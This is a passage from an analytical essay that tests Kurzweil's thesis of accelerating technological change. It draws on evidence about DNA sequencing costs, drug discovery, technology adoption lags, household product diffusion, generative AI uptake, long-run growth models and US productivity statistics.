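Medicine is a good test of Kurzweil's claim that fields speed up once they become information technologies, because part of it has clearly done so. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimated the cost of sequencing a human genome at about $95 million in 2001, $1,200 in 2015 and $500 in 2022. The cost fell by a factor of about 80,000 in the first fourteen years, much faster than Moore's law, but by only a little more than a factor of two in the next seven. So even DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in Farmer and Lafond's table, has not improved at a steady rate.

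Unlike computing, drug discovery became less productive for decades. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall. They called this "Eroom's law", after "Moore" spelled backwards. Much of the decline happened while computers, chemistry and gene sequencing were improving enormously. Scannell and others reported in 2020 that the decline had stopped around 2010 and partly reversed, and suggested that better information about the biology of disease was one reason. That gives Kurzweil's claim some support, though the recovery has been modest and far short of exponential growth.

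One explanation is that medicine needs more than data. Nordmann made this point about the "lab on a chip", a device that takes many measurements from a drop of blood and that some people expected to bring a second Moore's law in diagnosis. He wrote that doctors already had more data than they could use, and that more measurements wouldn't help much without advances in fields such as pathology and physiology. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* extends Allen and Greaves's argument to cancer and other diseases with both genetic and environmental causes. A commenter on the post preferred to call it a "coordination" brake, because people often have to solve a whole chain of problems before they get any benefit.

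Drug development is such a chain. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, two to design the molecule and eight to test it. If computers cut the design time to zero, the drug would still take eight years. Computers could help more by choosing better molecules, since roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. But even if every drug succeeded, approvals per trial would rise only about tenfold. To go further, developers would have to make trials much faster or cheaper, and better computers can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

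Kurzweil expects medicine to overcome such limits soon. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports his forecast that people will reach "longevity escape velocity" by 2029, when each year of medical progress will add at least a year to their remaining life expectancy. His 2009 forecast about rejuvenation for 2024 did not come true. The 2029 forecast is a stricter test of his claim than the price of sequencing, because it concerns how long people live rather than how much data their doctors have.

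## Are new technologies adopted faster than old ones?

Kurzweil also argues that people adopt new technologies faster than they used to. A chart in his 2005 book shows how long various inventions took to reach a quarter of the US population. The telephone took 35 years, radio 31, television 26, the personal computer 16 and the World Wide Web seven. But these figures depend on the starting date chosen for each invention. Television's 26 years begin with the demonstrations of 1926, two decades before Americans could buy sets in large numbers. Counting from 1946, when manufacturers resumed making sets after the war, television took five or six years, a little less than the Web.

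### Three ways to measure adoption

The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. Measuring it requires choosing an invention date.

Researchers can measure adoption speed by timing how long a product takes to get from one level of penetration to another, such as from 10% to 50% of households. This avoids having to choose a launch date, which is a less reliable starting point. *Wider Gaps in a Flatter World?* (Sood and Van den Bulte, 2016) notes that three studies of the microwave oven in the United States used three different launch dates, up to 11 years apart. However, starting at 10% leaves out the years before the product reached that level.

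Intensity of use is how much of a technology its adopters use. A country can adopt a technology early and still use little of it for decades. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) compiled records of about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries and found that the standard S-curve no longer fits once intensity is included. A likely reason is that the share of potential users who adopt a technology can't exceed 100%, while use per adopter has no such limit. For example, households that already have electricity can keep using more of it.

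### Two centuries of adoption lags

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over the past two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies. According to Sood and Van den Bulte, lags in this study shortened at almost the same rate before and after 1950. Lags therefore began shortening long before computers arrived, and they didn't shorten noticeably faster afterward.

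Few countries recorded when their first telephone or tractor arrived, so economists infer the date from how use grew afterwards. A simplified version of the equation is

$y = \beta_1 + \beta_2 t + \beta_3 \ln(t - \tau - D)$

Here $y$ is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use in year $t$, $\tau$ is the year of invention, $D$ is the adoption lag, and the $\beta$s are constants. The expression in brackets is the number of years since the country adopted the technology. Its logarithm rises steeply at first and then more slowly. If $\beta_3$ is 1, this term adds 50 percentage points to the steady annual growth rate of use two years after adoption, 10 points after ten years and 2 points after fifty. A country where growth is slowing quickly must therefore have adopted the technology recently.

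This method can estimate when a country adopted a technology even if the country's records begin later, but it assumes that each technology's curve has the same shape everywhere. Comin and Mestieri (2017) applied it to 25 technologies in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*. When they let the shape vary between countries, 94% of the curves showed no statistically clear difference from the common shape.

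In 2026, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, published an extended version of this work, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo. It covered 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding renewable energy, electric cars and mobile networks. The average lag was 41 years. The table gives some of the paper's estimates.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag (years) |
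|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Oxygen steel furnaces | 1950 | 14 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 |
| PCs | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 2G mobile networks | 1991 | 8 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

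Across all 31 technologies, the lag shrinks by about 1.1% for each year later that a technology was invented, so it halves roughly every 62 years. The long-run trend is clear but has large exceptions. Countries waited longer for solar power than they had for the telephone, and almost as long for electric cars as for conventional ones. These cases contradict the claim in a blog post by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), *Does technology spread faster than ever before?*, that "each generation of technology diffuses exponentially faster than the previous one".

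Regulation can also keep lags long. Genetically modified crops still take an average of 16.5 years to get from discovery to approval, according to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report* (2026). But knowledge about inventions spreads faster than it used to. WIPO found that the time before an invention is first cited in a foreign patent has halved in fifty years.

### How much of the recent drop is real?

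Fink and colleagues also looked separately at technologies invented before and after 1990. The lag falls by 0.9% for each later year of invention among the older technologies and by 5.7% among the newer ones, a rate that would halve lags every 12 years. But the newer group contains only three technologies, 2G, 3G and 4G, with 90 estimates in total. These are successive versions of one technology, and operators could put much of the new equipment on masts they already had. The average lag hardly changed between 2G and 3G, so the steep trend comes mostly from 4G.

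The choice of invention dates also makes adoption of recent technologies look faster. The lags for the three mobile standards start with commercial launches, such as Norway's 4G network in 2009, but the lag for mobile phones starts in 1973, when Motorola demonstrated a handheld prototype. Japan opened the first commercial mobile network in 1979, and counting from then would cut the average lag for mobile phones from 14 years to eight, the same as for 2G. The lag for electric cars also starts in 1973, with a General Motors prototype, and would almost vanish if it started around 2010, when the first modern mass-market models went on sale.

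The adoption lag for solar power is measured from a cell made at Bell Labs in 1954, when the technology was far too expensive for ordinary use. According to WIPO's figures for Germany, solar power took 29 years to get from prototype to market and another 25 to reach 1% of the market. Measuring from market entry would therefore cut the lag from 54 years to 25, which is still long.

Recent technologies are also too new to show long lags. Suppose a technology reaches one new country each year for 60 years. The final average lag is about 30 years, but a researcher who looks after 14 years sees only the first 14 countries, whose average lag is 7.5 years. The data for 4G end in 2023, 14 years after its launch.

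The start date of the data can also distort the estimates. Zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, so the equation can't place adoption later than a country's first data point. For tractors, the median lag and the 99th percentile are both 69 years, which implies that about half of the countries adopted tractors in 1961. For fertilizer, both figures are 51 years, which also implies 1961. The probable explanation is that the United Nations' main series of agricultural statistics begins in 1961, since so many countries are unlikely to have adopted both technologies in the same year. The 4G data begin in 2012, so the lag can't exceed three years in any country with data from the start.

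Fink and colleagues considered the estimates both plausible and precise for only 57% of country-technology pairs. For 2G, the figure was 23 of 110 countries. Under their plausibility test, an estimated adoption date can be up to ten years before the technology was invented. That margin hardly matters for steamships, but it is five times the average adoption lag for 4G.

The study's headline result is that adoption lags fell from 50 years before 1950 to 15 years after 2000. The 15-year figure doesn't match the study's detailed estimates. The only technologies in the data from after 2000 are 3G and 4G, and their lags average about five years. The average lag is about 17 years for technologies invented since 1950 and about 55 years for earlier ones, so the headline result may actually compare those two periods.

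Even among technologies invented since 1950, adoption lags show little sign of a trend until the internet. Oxygen steel furnaces (1950) and kidney transplants (1954) had an average lag of 14 years, and so did mobile phones and PCs (both 1973). The data therefore support a gradual shortening of lags since the early industrial era much better than a sudden acceleration in recent decades.

### Arriving sooner, but not always used as much

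Adoption lags have shortened most in poorer countries, which used to wait longest, but the gap between rich and poor countries in how much they use new technologies has widened. Comin and Mestieri found that non-Western countries used a technology 47% as intensively as Western ones on average, and that the gap was wider for recent technologies than for those invented 200 years ago.

Fink and colleagues found much the same gap, except for mobile networks, where it was reversed. They estimated that intensity of use for 4G in developing countries was 135% of the level in advanced economies. However, the underlying data cover everyone within reach of a network, including people who have no phone or can't afford to use the network. 5G coverage is also uneven. According to WIPO, 5G networks covered half of the world's population in under five years, but in 2023 coverage was 74% in Europe and only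 12% in Africa.

Sood and Van den Bulte found a similar gap in household goods. They followed 15 products in 86 countries from 1977 to 2010, starting when each product had reached 1% of a country's households. Richer countries reached both 10% and 50% faster. Their lead in reaching 10% stayed about the same, but their lead in reaching 50% grew. In India, none of the products went from 1% to 50% in that period. A global average can therefore show faster adoption because well-off households buy new products sooner, even if most families in poor countries still wait a long time.

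### What happened in American homes

Kurzweil's chart is about the United States, where records of household goods are better. Van den Bulte (2000), in *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, analysed 31 electrical products in American homes between 1923 and 1996. He used the logistic curve, which for this purpose we can write as

$P(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-b(t-m)}}$

where $P$ is penetration, $K$ is its ceiling, $m$ is the year when the product is halfway there, and $b$ sets the speed. When penetration is 10% of the ceiling, there is one owner for every nine households that will buy later. At 90%, there are nine owners for every one still to come. This ratio has to grow 81-fold, and it multiplies by $e^b$ each year, so the time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling is

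$T = \frac{\ln 81}{b} \approx \frac{4.39}{b}$

Van den Bulte estimated that a product that reached 5% of households in 1946 took 13.8 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, and that one that reached 5% in 1980 took 6.9 years. These times make $b$ about 0.32 and 0.64, respectively. While most eventual buyers have yet to buy, the number of owners grows by about 37% a year for the first product and 89% for the second. The speed of adoption doubled in 34 years, an increase of roughly 2% a year.

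But nearly all of the variation in speed was associated with purchasing power, unemployment, demographic change and the kind of product. Once Van den Bulte controlled for these, no trend remained. Households in 1980 apparently bought new products faster because they had more money and manufacturers were offering different kinds of goods. He found no need to assume that people had become more eager for novelty. Kurzweil could reply that technology helped to raise incomes, so part of the income effect is itself an effect of technology. That is reasonable, but it means that faster adoption depends on incomes continuing to rise.

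Some of the products that spread fastest were old ones. Van den Bulte found that once radio, television and mobile phones had reached 5% of households, they spread faster than most of the other products in his study, even though they needed expensive infrastructure. According to the US censuses, radio ownership rose during the Depression, from about 40% of households in 1930 to more than 80% in 1940. By Nielsen's estimates, television went from 9% of households in 1950 to about 65% in 1955.

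Other researchers have found less acceleration. Sood and Van den Bulte's review cites several studies with mixed or negative results, and concludes that there was "no compelling evidence yet of broad diffusion acceleration". One of those studies, from 1992, found no relationship between the year a home appliance was introduced and how quickly it was adopted.

Part of the problem is that nobody knows a product's ceiling while it is still spreading. Suppose a new product has reached 20% of households in five years. A researcher who estimates a ceiling of 22% will conclude that it has spread very quickly and is almost finished, but if the true ceiling is 80%, it is only a quarter of the way there. Estimated ceilings tend to be too low when the data series is short, which makes recent products seem to spread faster than they do.

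Sood and Van den Bulte avoided estimating ceilings by looking at how often products reached 10% or 50% of all households. For each year, they calculated the share of products still below 10% that crossed it. This share rose over time, but the products were also getting older and reaching the steep part of their S-curves. When they allowed for age, they found no acceleration in reaching 10%.

Acceleration is easier to find in the earliest stage of adoption. Marketing researchers compared 39 generations of technology, such as video recorders and the DVD players that replaced them, across 12 markets. The average time to "takeoff", the point when slow early sales turn into rapid growth, fell from 17 years for products introduced before 1940 to less than four for those introduced between 1940 and 1980, and to about a year and a half after that. Later generations took off sooner, but they didn't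 grow faster afterwards. The passage of time explained the earlier takeoffs better than the number of generations did. Better communications and more experienced suppliers may have helped.

### Do products spread faster when they improve faster?

Cheaper and better products should attract buyers sooner, so rapid technical progress might explain some of the acceleration. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* tested this with 18 products in the United States, most of them household goods. The table converts some of the paper's speed data into years.

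| Product | Market entry | Years from entry to 10% of households | Years from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1898 | 17 | 11 |
| Washing machine | 1904 | 26 | 35 |
| Refrigerator | 1918 | 13 | 11 |
| Video recorder | 1965 | 19 | 5 |
| PC | 1975 | 11 | 14 |
| Laptop | 1981 | 19 | 10 |
| Mobile phone | 1983 | 11 | 7 |
| Internet | 1989 | 6 | 6 |
| DVD player | 1997 | 3 | 4 |

Newer products generally spread faster, but computers were not especially quick. The PC took 25 years to reach half of American households, a year longer than the refrigerator. The laptop took 29 years, a year longer than the car. Television went from 9% to 65% in five years, a faster rise than the internet's from 10% to 50%.

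The 18 products tended to spread faster when the technology behind them improved faster. Products with an improvement rate ten percentage points higher spread about 36% faster until they reached 10% penetration, or about 24% faster after adjusting for price and type of buyer. Between 30% and 50% penetration, the relationship was no longer statistically significant, probably because the most interested buyers already had the product.

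This evidence can't show whether the newer products were adopted faster because they improved faster or because they came later. The products based on engines or electric motors, which improved slowly, all entered the market before 1940, while the others, which improved quickly, all entered after 1960. Higher incomes, easier credit or better advertising could therefore produce the same pattern.

### Generative AI

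Generative AI, which produces text, images and code, became a mass-market product when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) found in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* that 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using it by late 2024. It had spread faster overall than the PC or the internet, though at work it had spread about as fast as the PC. They dated the PC from the IBM PC in 1981 and the internet from its opening to commercial traffic in 1995. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, a study by the AI company Anthropic, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) wrote that the internet took around five years to reach the adoption level AI reached in two.

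Launch dates make sense for comparing mass-market products, but they give a much shorter lag than early prototypes would. ChatGPT came 56 years after ELIZA, the first well-known chatbot, which dates from 1966. That lag is the same as for solar power. ELIZA was far more primitive than ChatGPT, but the solar cell of 1954 was also much more primitive than today's panels.

Growth since 2024 has been less unusual. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* puts the share of adults using generative AI at 54.6%, ten percentage points more than a year before. More recent survey data in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work* show personal use rising from 45.9% of adults in the second quarter of 2025 to 54.8% a year later. Video recorders, DVD players and the internet also gained about ten points a year as they spread from 30% to 50% of American households. The comparison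 between individuals and households is imperfect, because one buyer can make a whole household count. Still, AI stands out mainly for how fast it spread in its first two years.

These figures include people who have barely begun to use AI. The survey asks employed people, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", according to the notes to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. Someone who asks a chatbot one question a month can truthfully answer yes. In late 2024, 27% of workers had used generative AI for their job in the previous week, but only 10% used it every workday. Two years later, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, November 2026) reported that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

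Measured adoption by firms depends even more on what one counts. Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 show a quarter of US businesses using AI. An earlier estimate was 18% of firms, while another was that firms using AI accounted for 78% of employment. The trade publication TechInformed explains that both can be right because firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but only 26.6% of employment, and large employers have adopted AI earlier. The 78% figure also includes people who don't use AI themselves but work for a firm that does.

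Many firms that have adopted AI still make limited use of it. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* reports that 34% of businesses surveyed in Missouri, Arkansas and neighbouring states in May 2026 said a small share of their employees used AI tools regularly. A separate St. Louis Fed analysis found that an average of 20% of firms across 32 European countries used AI. The share was above 35% in Denmark, Finland and Sweden and below 10% in Greece, Poland and Romania, among others. Richer countries had adopted more, as they had with computers and the internet.

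Countries differ even more in how much their people use AI. WIPO reports that people in virtually every country had tried ChatGPT within days of its release, so the adoption lag was close to zero. But Appel and colleagues found that Singapore's share of the use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, was about 4.6 times its share of the working-age population, while Nigeria's was 0.2 times. On average, a working-age person in Singapore therefore used Claude about 23 times as much as one in Nigeria. Claude is only one company's product, and people in some countries may prefer others, but brand preference alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

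People may be relying on AI more as they get used to it. Between the winter of 2024–25 and August 2025, the share of Claude conversations in which users handed over a complete task rose from 27% to 39%. The models improved and new users joined during that period, so the rise can't be attributed to growing trust alone.

AI spread so quickly partly because it runs on devices people already own. In 1981 the IBM PC cost at least $1,565, and a buyer had to find room for it and learn to use it. ChatGPT was free, worked in a web browser and took instructions in ordinary language, so its early growth is more like that of a new website than a new machine. Websites and apps also spread much faster when they can draw on an existing user base. In July 2023 Threads, a social network that people could join with their Instagram accounts, gained 100 million users in five days. ChatGPT had taken about two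 months to reach that number, though few people would consider Threads the more important invention.

Kurzweil could fairly count this as feedback, since earlier technology made later technology easier to adopt. The internet and smartphones took decades to build and buy, but anything that runs on them can now reach a billion people quickly. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Household robots and heat pumps don't have the same head start, because someone still has to manufacture, pay for and install them in each home.

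## Does economic growth show technological acceleration?

Economic output is a rough guide to how much technology adds to what people can produce, but a better one than adoption figures, which only show how many people have a technology. The percentage growth rate of world output has risen over the past ten thousand years. In the United States, however, productivity has grown more slowly since about 1970 than in the fifty years before.

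### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) combines two assumptions to explain the long-run rise. The first is that a larger population produces more inventions, because each person has some chance of inventing something and everyone can use the result. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that for most of history better technology supported a larger population without making people richer.

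With a fixed amount of land, Kremer writes output as

$Y = A\,p^{\alpha}$

where $A$ is the level of technology, $p$ is population and $\alpha$ is less than 1, so each extra worker adds less than the last. If income per person stays at subsistence, population grows $1/(1-\alpha)$ times as fast as technology. Technology grows at the rate $g\,p$, where $g$ is research productivity per person. Together these give

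$\frac{p'}{p} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\,p$

The percentage growth rate is therefore proportional to population. If $p_0$ is the starting population and $r_0$ its growth rate, the solution is

$p(t) = \frac{p_0}{1 - r_0 t}$

which becomes infinite after $1/r_0$ years. A population that starts out growing at 1% a year doubles in 50 years, doubles again in 25, then in 12.5, and reaches infinity in 100.

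In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and, apparently as a joke, predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. On that date, the population was about 8.3 billion. Kremer found that, until recently, the population growth rate had been roughly proportional to population. Each extra billion people went with about half a percentage point more annual growth. He expected growth to slow because people have fewer children once incomes rise far enough.

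Scott Alexander's blog post *1960* claims that even an ancient Egyptian economist with modern methods would have projected infinity around the early twenty-first century. The table tests this claim by applying the $1/r_0$ rule to Kremer's population figures and an approximate recent figure.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Projected date of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.0045% | 12,200 CE |
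| 5000 BCE | 5 | 0.034% | 2000 BCE |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 0.14% | 280 BCE |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.056% | 1790 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 1900 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 2020 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 2010 |
| 2026 | 8,300 | 0.85% | 2140 |

The projected date varies by thousands of years in the ancient figures. It settles near the present only in the last few centuries, and since 1960 it has moved away again.

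Kremer's more original evidence comes from regions that lost contact when the seas rose after the last ice age. His model implies that larger regions, which began with more people, would develop faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, in the same order as their land areas. The chance of four regions falling into that order at random is 1 in 24. On tiny Flinders Island, the last inhabitants had died out. The pattern supports the idea that population matters, but four cases can't rule out other causes, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate.

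### One curve or a few steps?

The growth rate of total output can rise even if every sector grows at a constant rate. Suppose a traditional sector makes up 99% of an economy and grows at 0.1% a year, while a new sector makes up 1% and grows at 4%. Overall growth starts at about 0.14%. After about 118 years the sectors are equal in size and overall growth is about 2%. It then levels off near 4%. Someone who measured only the first century or so might easily conclude that growth would keep accelerating.

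*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes economic history as a series of periods, each with its own exponential growth rate. In Hanson's preferred version, output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it is moving toward a doubling every 6.3 years under industry. His curves missed the data by less than 2% on average, compared with 10% for the best simple curve that reaches infinity, but his model has an advantage in that comparison because it has more adjustable parameters. Growth also hasn't sped up as his preferred version implies. A doubling every 6.3 years means growth of about 12% a year, but world output took 19 years to double after 2000.

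David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) returned to a single accelerating process but added random shocks, so that a plague or war could change the later path. He fitted the model to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and got a median date of 2047 for infinite output, give or take 16 years. Roodman doesn't take infinity literally. When he extended the model to include natural resources that growth depletes, output exploded and then collapsed.

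His model fits the past two centuries poorly. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than at least 90% of the paths he simulated from earlier data, which suggests that the industrial revolution broke with the previous trend. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts. The simple curve he used to illustrate the trend reaches an output of $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. It implies growth of about 6% a year in 2019 and 8.5% in 2026, while the world economy has been growing at about 3%.

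The ancient data are too poor for better statistical methods to settle whether growth accelerated continuously. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel traces Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative source. He concludes that a one-off transition around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long accelerating trend. In Kremer's figures, population nearly quadrupled between 4000 and 2000 BCE while its growth rate stayed between 0.06% and 0.07% a year. That looks more like Hanson's steady farming mode than Kremer's model, though the numbers are too uncertain to be more than weak evidence.

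The output data aren't independent of the population data either. Roodman's series begins with 4 million people producing $400 each, and until 1800 it mostly follows population. Hanson used estimates by the economist Brad DeLong (1998), who inferred early incomes from population growth. All three models therefore depend heavily on the same guesses about past population.

### Why growth stopped speeding up

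In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson writes that output per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years. He argues that one theory can explain both this steady growth and the acceleration that came before it. In this theory, before the late nineteenth century, more output allowed more people to survive, and more people produced more ideas. Then families in richer countries began having fewer children, so higher output no longer led to a larger population.

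This break in the loop matters more if research productivity is falling, because steady growth then requires ever more researchers. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson points out that models with this feature give no reason to expect growth to have accelerated since 1880. They still allow acceleration if more output leads to a larger population. But world population growth has halved since its peak of 2.1% in 1968. The number of researchers has risen much faster than population, which has delayed the effect of slower population growth, but the share of a country's workers who do research can't keep rising forever.

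Nordmann raises a different objection, that a chart of productivity since the dawn of humanity reflects more than technology. He attributes the steep rise after 1750 to the spread of capitalism, with its new markets and ever finer division of labour. This is a good objection to using total output to measure invention, because a village that starts trading its surplus grain for cloth can become richer without inventing anything. But technology and markets are hard to separate, because railways and steamships created many of the new markets.

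### Productivity since 1890

To get closer to technology, economists estimate how much growth remains after accounting for capital and labour:

$\text{TFP growth} = g_Y - s\,g_K - (1-s)\,g_L$

Here $g_Y$, $g_K$ and $g_L$ are the growth rates of output, capital and labour, and $s$ is capital's share of income. If output and capital both grow by 3%, labour grows by 1% and capital's share is one third, total factor productivity (TFP) grows by about 1.3%. This remainder still includes the effects of better management, wider markets and measurement errors, so using it only partly resolves Nordmann's objection.

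Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) gives estimates for the United States. The last column shows how long productivity would take to double at each rate.

| Period | TFP growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | about 0.5% | 140 years |
| 1920–1970 | 1.89% | 37 years |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57% | 122 years |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03% | 68 years |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40% | 174 years |

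Productivity growth accelerated in the first half of the twentieth century, peaked around mid-century, and hasn't returned to that rate. The peak came decades after the inventions usually credited with it. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882, but electric motors didn't supply half of the power in American factories until around 1920. Factory owners got the full benefit only after they rearranged their buildings around individual motors. A productivity boom can therefore be a better guide to when businesses learned to use an invention than to when somebody made it.

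Western Europe and Japan grew even faster after the Second World War, partly because they were adopting methods already used in America. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness says the European Union's labour productivity rose from 22% of the American level in 1945 to 95% in 1995, then fell below 80%. Europe largely missed the revival in American productivity growth from 1995 to 2004, when companies invested heavily in computers and retailers reorganized around them. Since then, productivity growth has been slow in most rich countries.

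Labour productivity, or output per hour, is available sooner than TFP, but it also rises when workers get more equipment. In the United States it grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.3% from 2005 to 2015. Growth since the end of 2019 has averaged about 2% a year, close to the average since 1947. In January 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported growth at an annual rate of 4.9% for the third quarter of 2025. Quarterly figures are volatile, though, and productivity that quarter was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier.

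We can test one reading of Kurzweil against these numbers. In an essay quoted on Econlib (2005), the economist Arnold Kling reasoned that if technological innovation doubles every decade, productivity growth should too. Starting from 3.5% a year in the decade to 2005, it would reach 7% in the next decade and 14% in the one after. Output per hour would then have risen about sevenfold by 2025, but it rose by a little over a third. As a commenter on Econlib pointed out, the rate of innovation could still have doubled if each innovation added less to productivity. Kurzweil's claim about innovation could then be true, but it would matter much less for living standards.

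### Is the missing growth hidden in free products?

People who believe progress is rapid often reply that official statistics miss the benefits of digital products. People use search engines, maps and video calls without paying, so these services add little directly to measured consumer spending. In surveys, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2019) found that the median American would want $17,530 to give up search engines for a year and $8,414 to give up email. If 250 million adults each valued search engines at $17,530, the total would be more than $4 trillion a year.

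Gross domestic product has never counted the full value people get from what they buy. For example, people would demand far more than the price of electricity or antibiotics to give them up. Uncounted benefits can explain the slowdown only if they grew faster after 2004 than before, and surveys about giving up a product today can't establish whether they did.

Chad Syverson tested the mismeasurement explanation in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017) by calculating how much output would have to be missing from the statistics. If productivity had kept growing at 2.8% a year after 2004, it would have been about 17.5% higher by 2015, adding roughly $3 trillion to annual output. Even the largest estimate of the internet's benefits that he found in earlier research covered less than a third of that gap.

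Syverson also compared dozens of countries and found no relationship between the size of the slowdown and how much people used information technology. If uncounted digital products had caused the slowdown, it should have been larger where people used more of this technology. In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016), David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf found that statisticians had also underestimated improvements in computers before 2004, when America produced more computers. Correcting this makes earlier growth look faster and the slowdown slightly worse. Official statistics miss benefits, but the evidence suggests that most of the slowdown was real.

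### Testing for an economic singularity

Computing could also be improving very fast but still make up too little of the economy to raise overall growth much. If computers account for 2% of spending and improve by 10% a year, they add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. As they get cheaper, people buy more of them, but spending on them rises only if the quantity bought grows faster than the price falls.

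Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution. When the elasticity is above 1, spending shifts toward the product that is getting cheaper, and when it is below 1, spending shifts away. In Nordhaus's example, which uses an elasticity of 1.25, computers' share of spending rises from 2% to 2.6% in a decade, close to what had happened in the United States. That increase adds only 0.06 percentage points to annual growth.

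Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked whether such shifts could eventually produce growth of more than 20% a year. In his simulation, information capital, such as computers and software, gradually replaces labour, and growth passes that rate when capital receives about 80% of income. Hanson notes in *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes. The table shows six signs that Nordhaus looked for in American data.

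| Sign of approaching singularity | What he found |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Unclear |
| Productivity growth accelerates | No |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, but about a century from the threshold |
| Capital grows faster than output | No |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Yes, but more than a century from the threshold |
| Productivity accelerates outside information technology | No |

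The last test also helps check for mismeasurement. If statisticians had missed huge improvements in the computers that businesses buy, the companies using them should have shown faster productivity growth. Nordhaus found no such broad acceleration.

He concluded that the singularity was not near. He has strong evidence that none was under way when he collected his data, but weaker evidence about how far off one might be. He got the estimate of a century by assuming that capital's share would keep rising by about half a percentage point a year. Kurzweil would call this intuitive linear thinking, with some justification, since the simulation itself involves acceleration. The data also predate generative AI, which can do many tasks that earlier software couldn't.

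### What AI has added so far

Researchers have measured large gains from AI on some tasks. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15%, and by about twice that for less experienced agents. The effect on a whole economy is smaller because people use AI for only part of their work. If it makes workers 15% faster at tasks that take up a fifth of their time, overall output per hour rises by about 2.7%. This gain happens only once, so productivity growth stays higher only if AI keeps getting better or people keep finding new uses for it.

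*The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* estimated that generative AI might have raised US labour productivity by up to 1.3% since the release of ChatGPT. That would be roughly 0.4 percentage points a year over about three years, a noticeable contribution to growth of about 2%. But the estimate relies on workers' own reports of time saved and assumes that they used that time productively. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked survey answers from 25,000 workers to official records and found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours worked through 2024.

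Companies report only modest effects too. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, published in early 2026, more than 80% of firms said that AI had not affected their productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, firms expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. *The State of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, and that this share had stopped rising. Profits are an imperfect measure of AI's benefits because competition can lead companies to pass those benefits on to customers as lower prices.

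Statistics may also understate a new technology's contribution while businesses are still learning to use it. A company that spends a year retraining staff and redesigning its work around AI uses many hours of labour, but statisticians don't count the improved organization as output. Measured productivity therefore falls at first, then rises when the new way of working starts to increase output. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson call this pattern the "productivity J-curve". The theory gives a reason to expect larger gains later, but the early figures would be just as weak for a technology that never produced them.

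## Did earlier inventions change everyday life more?

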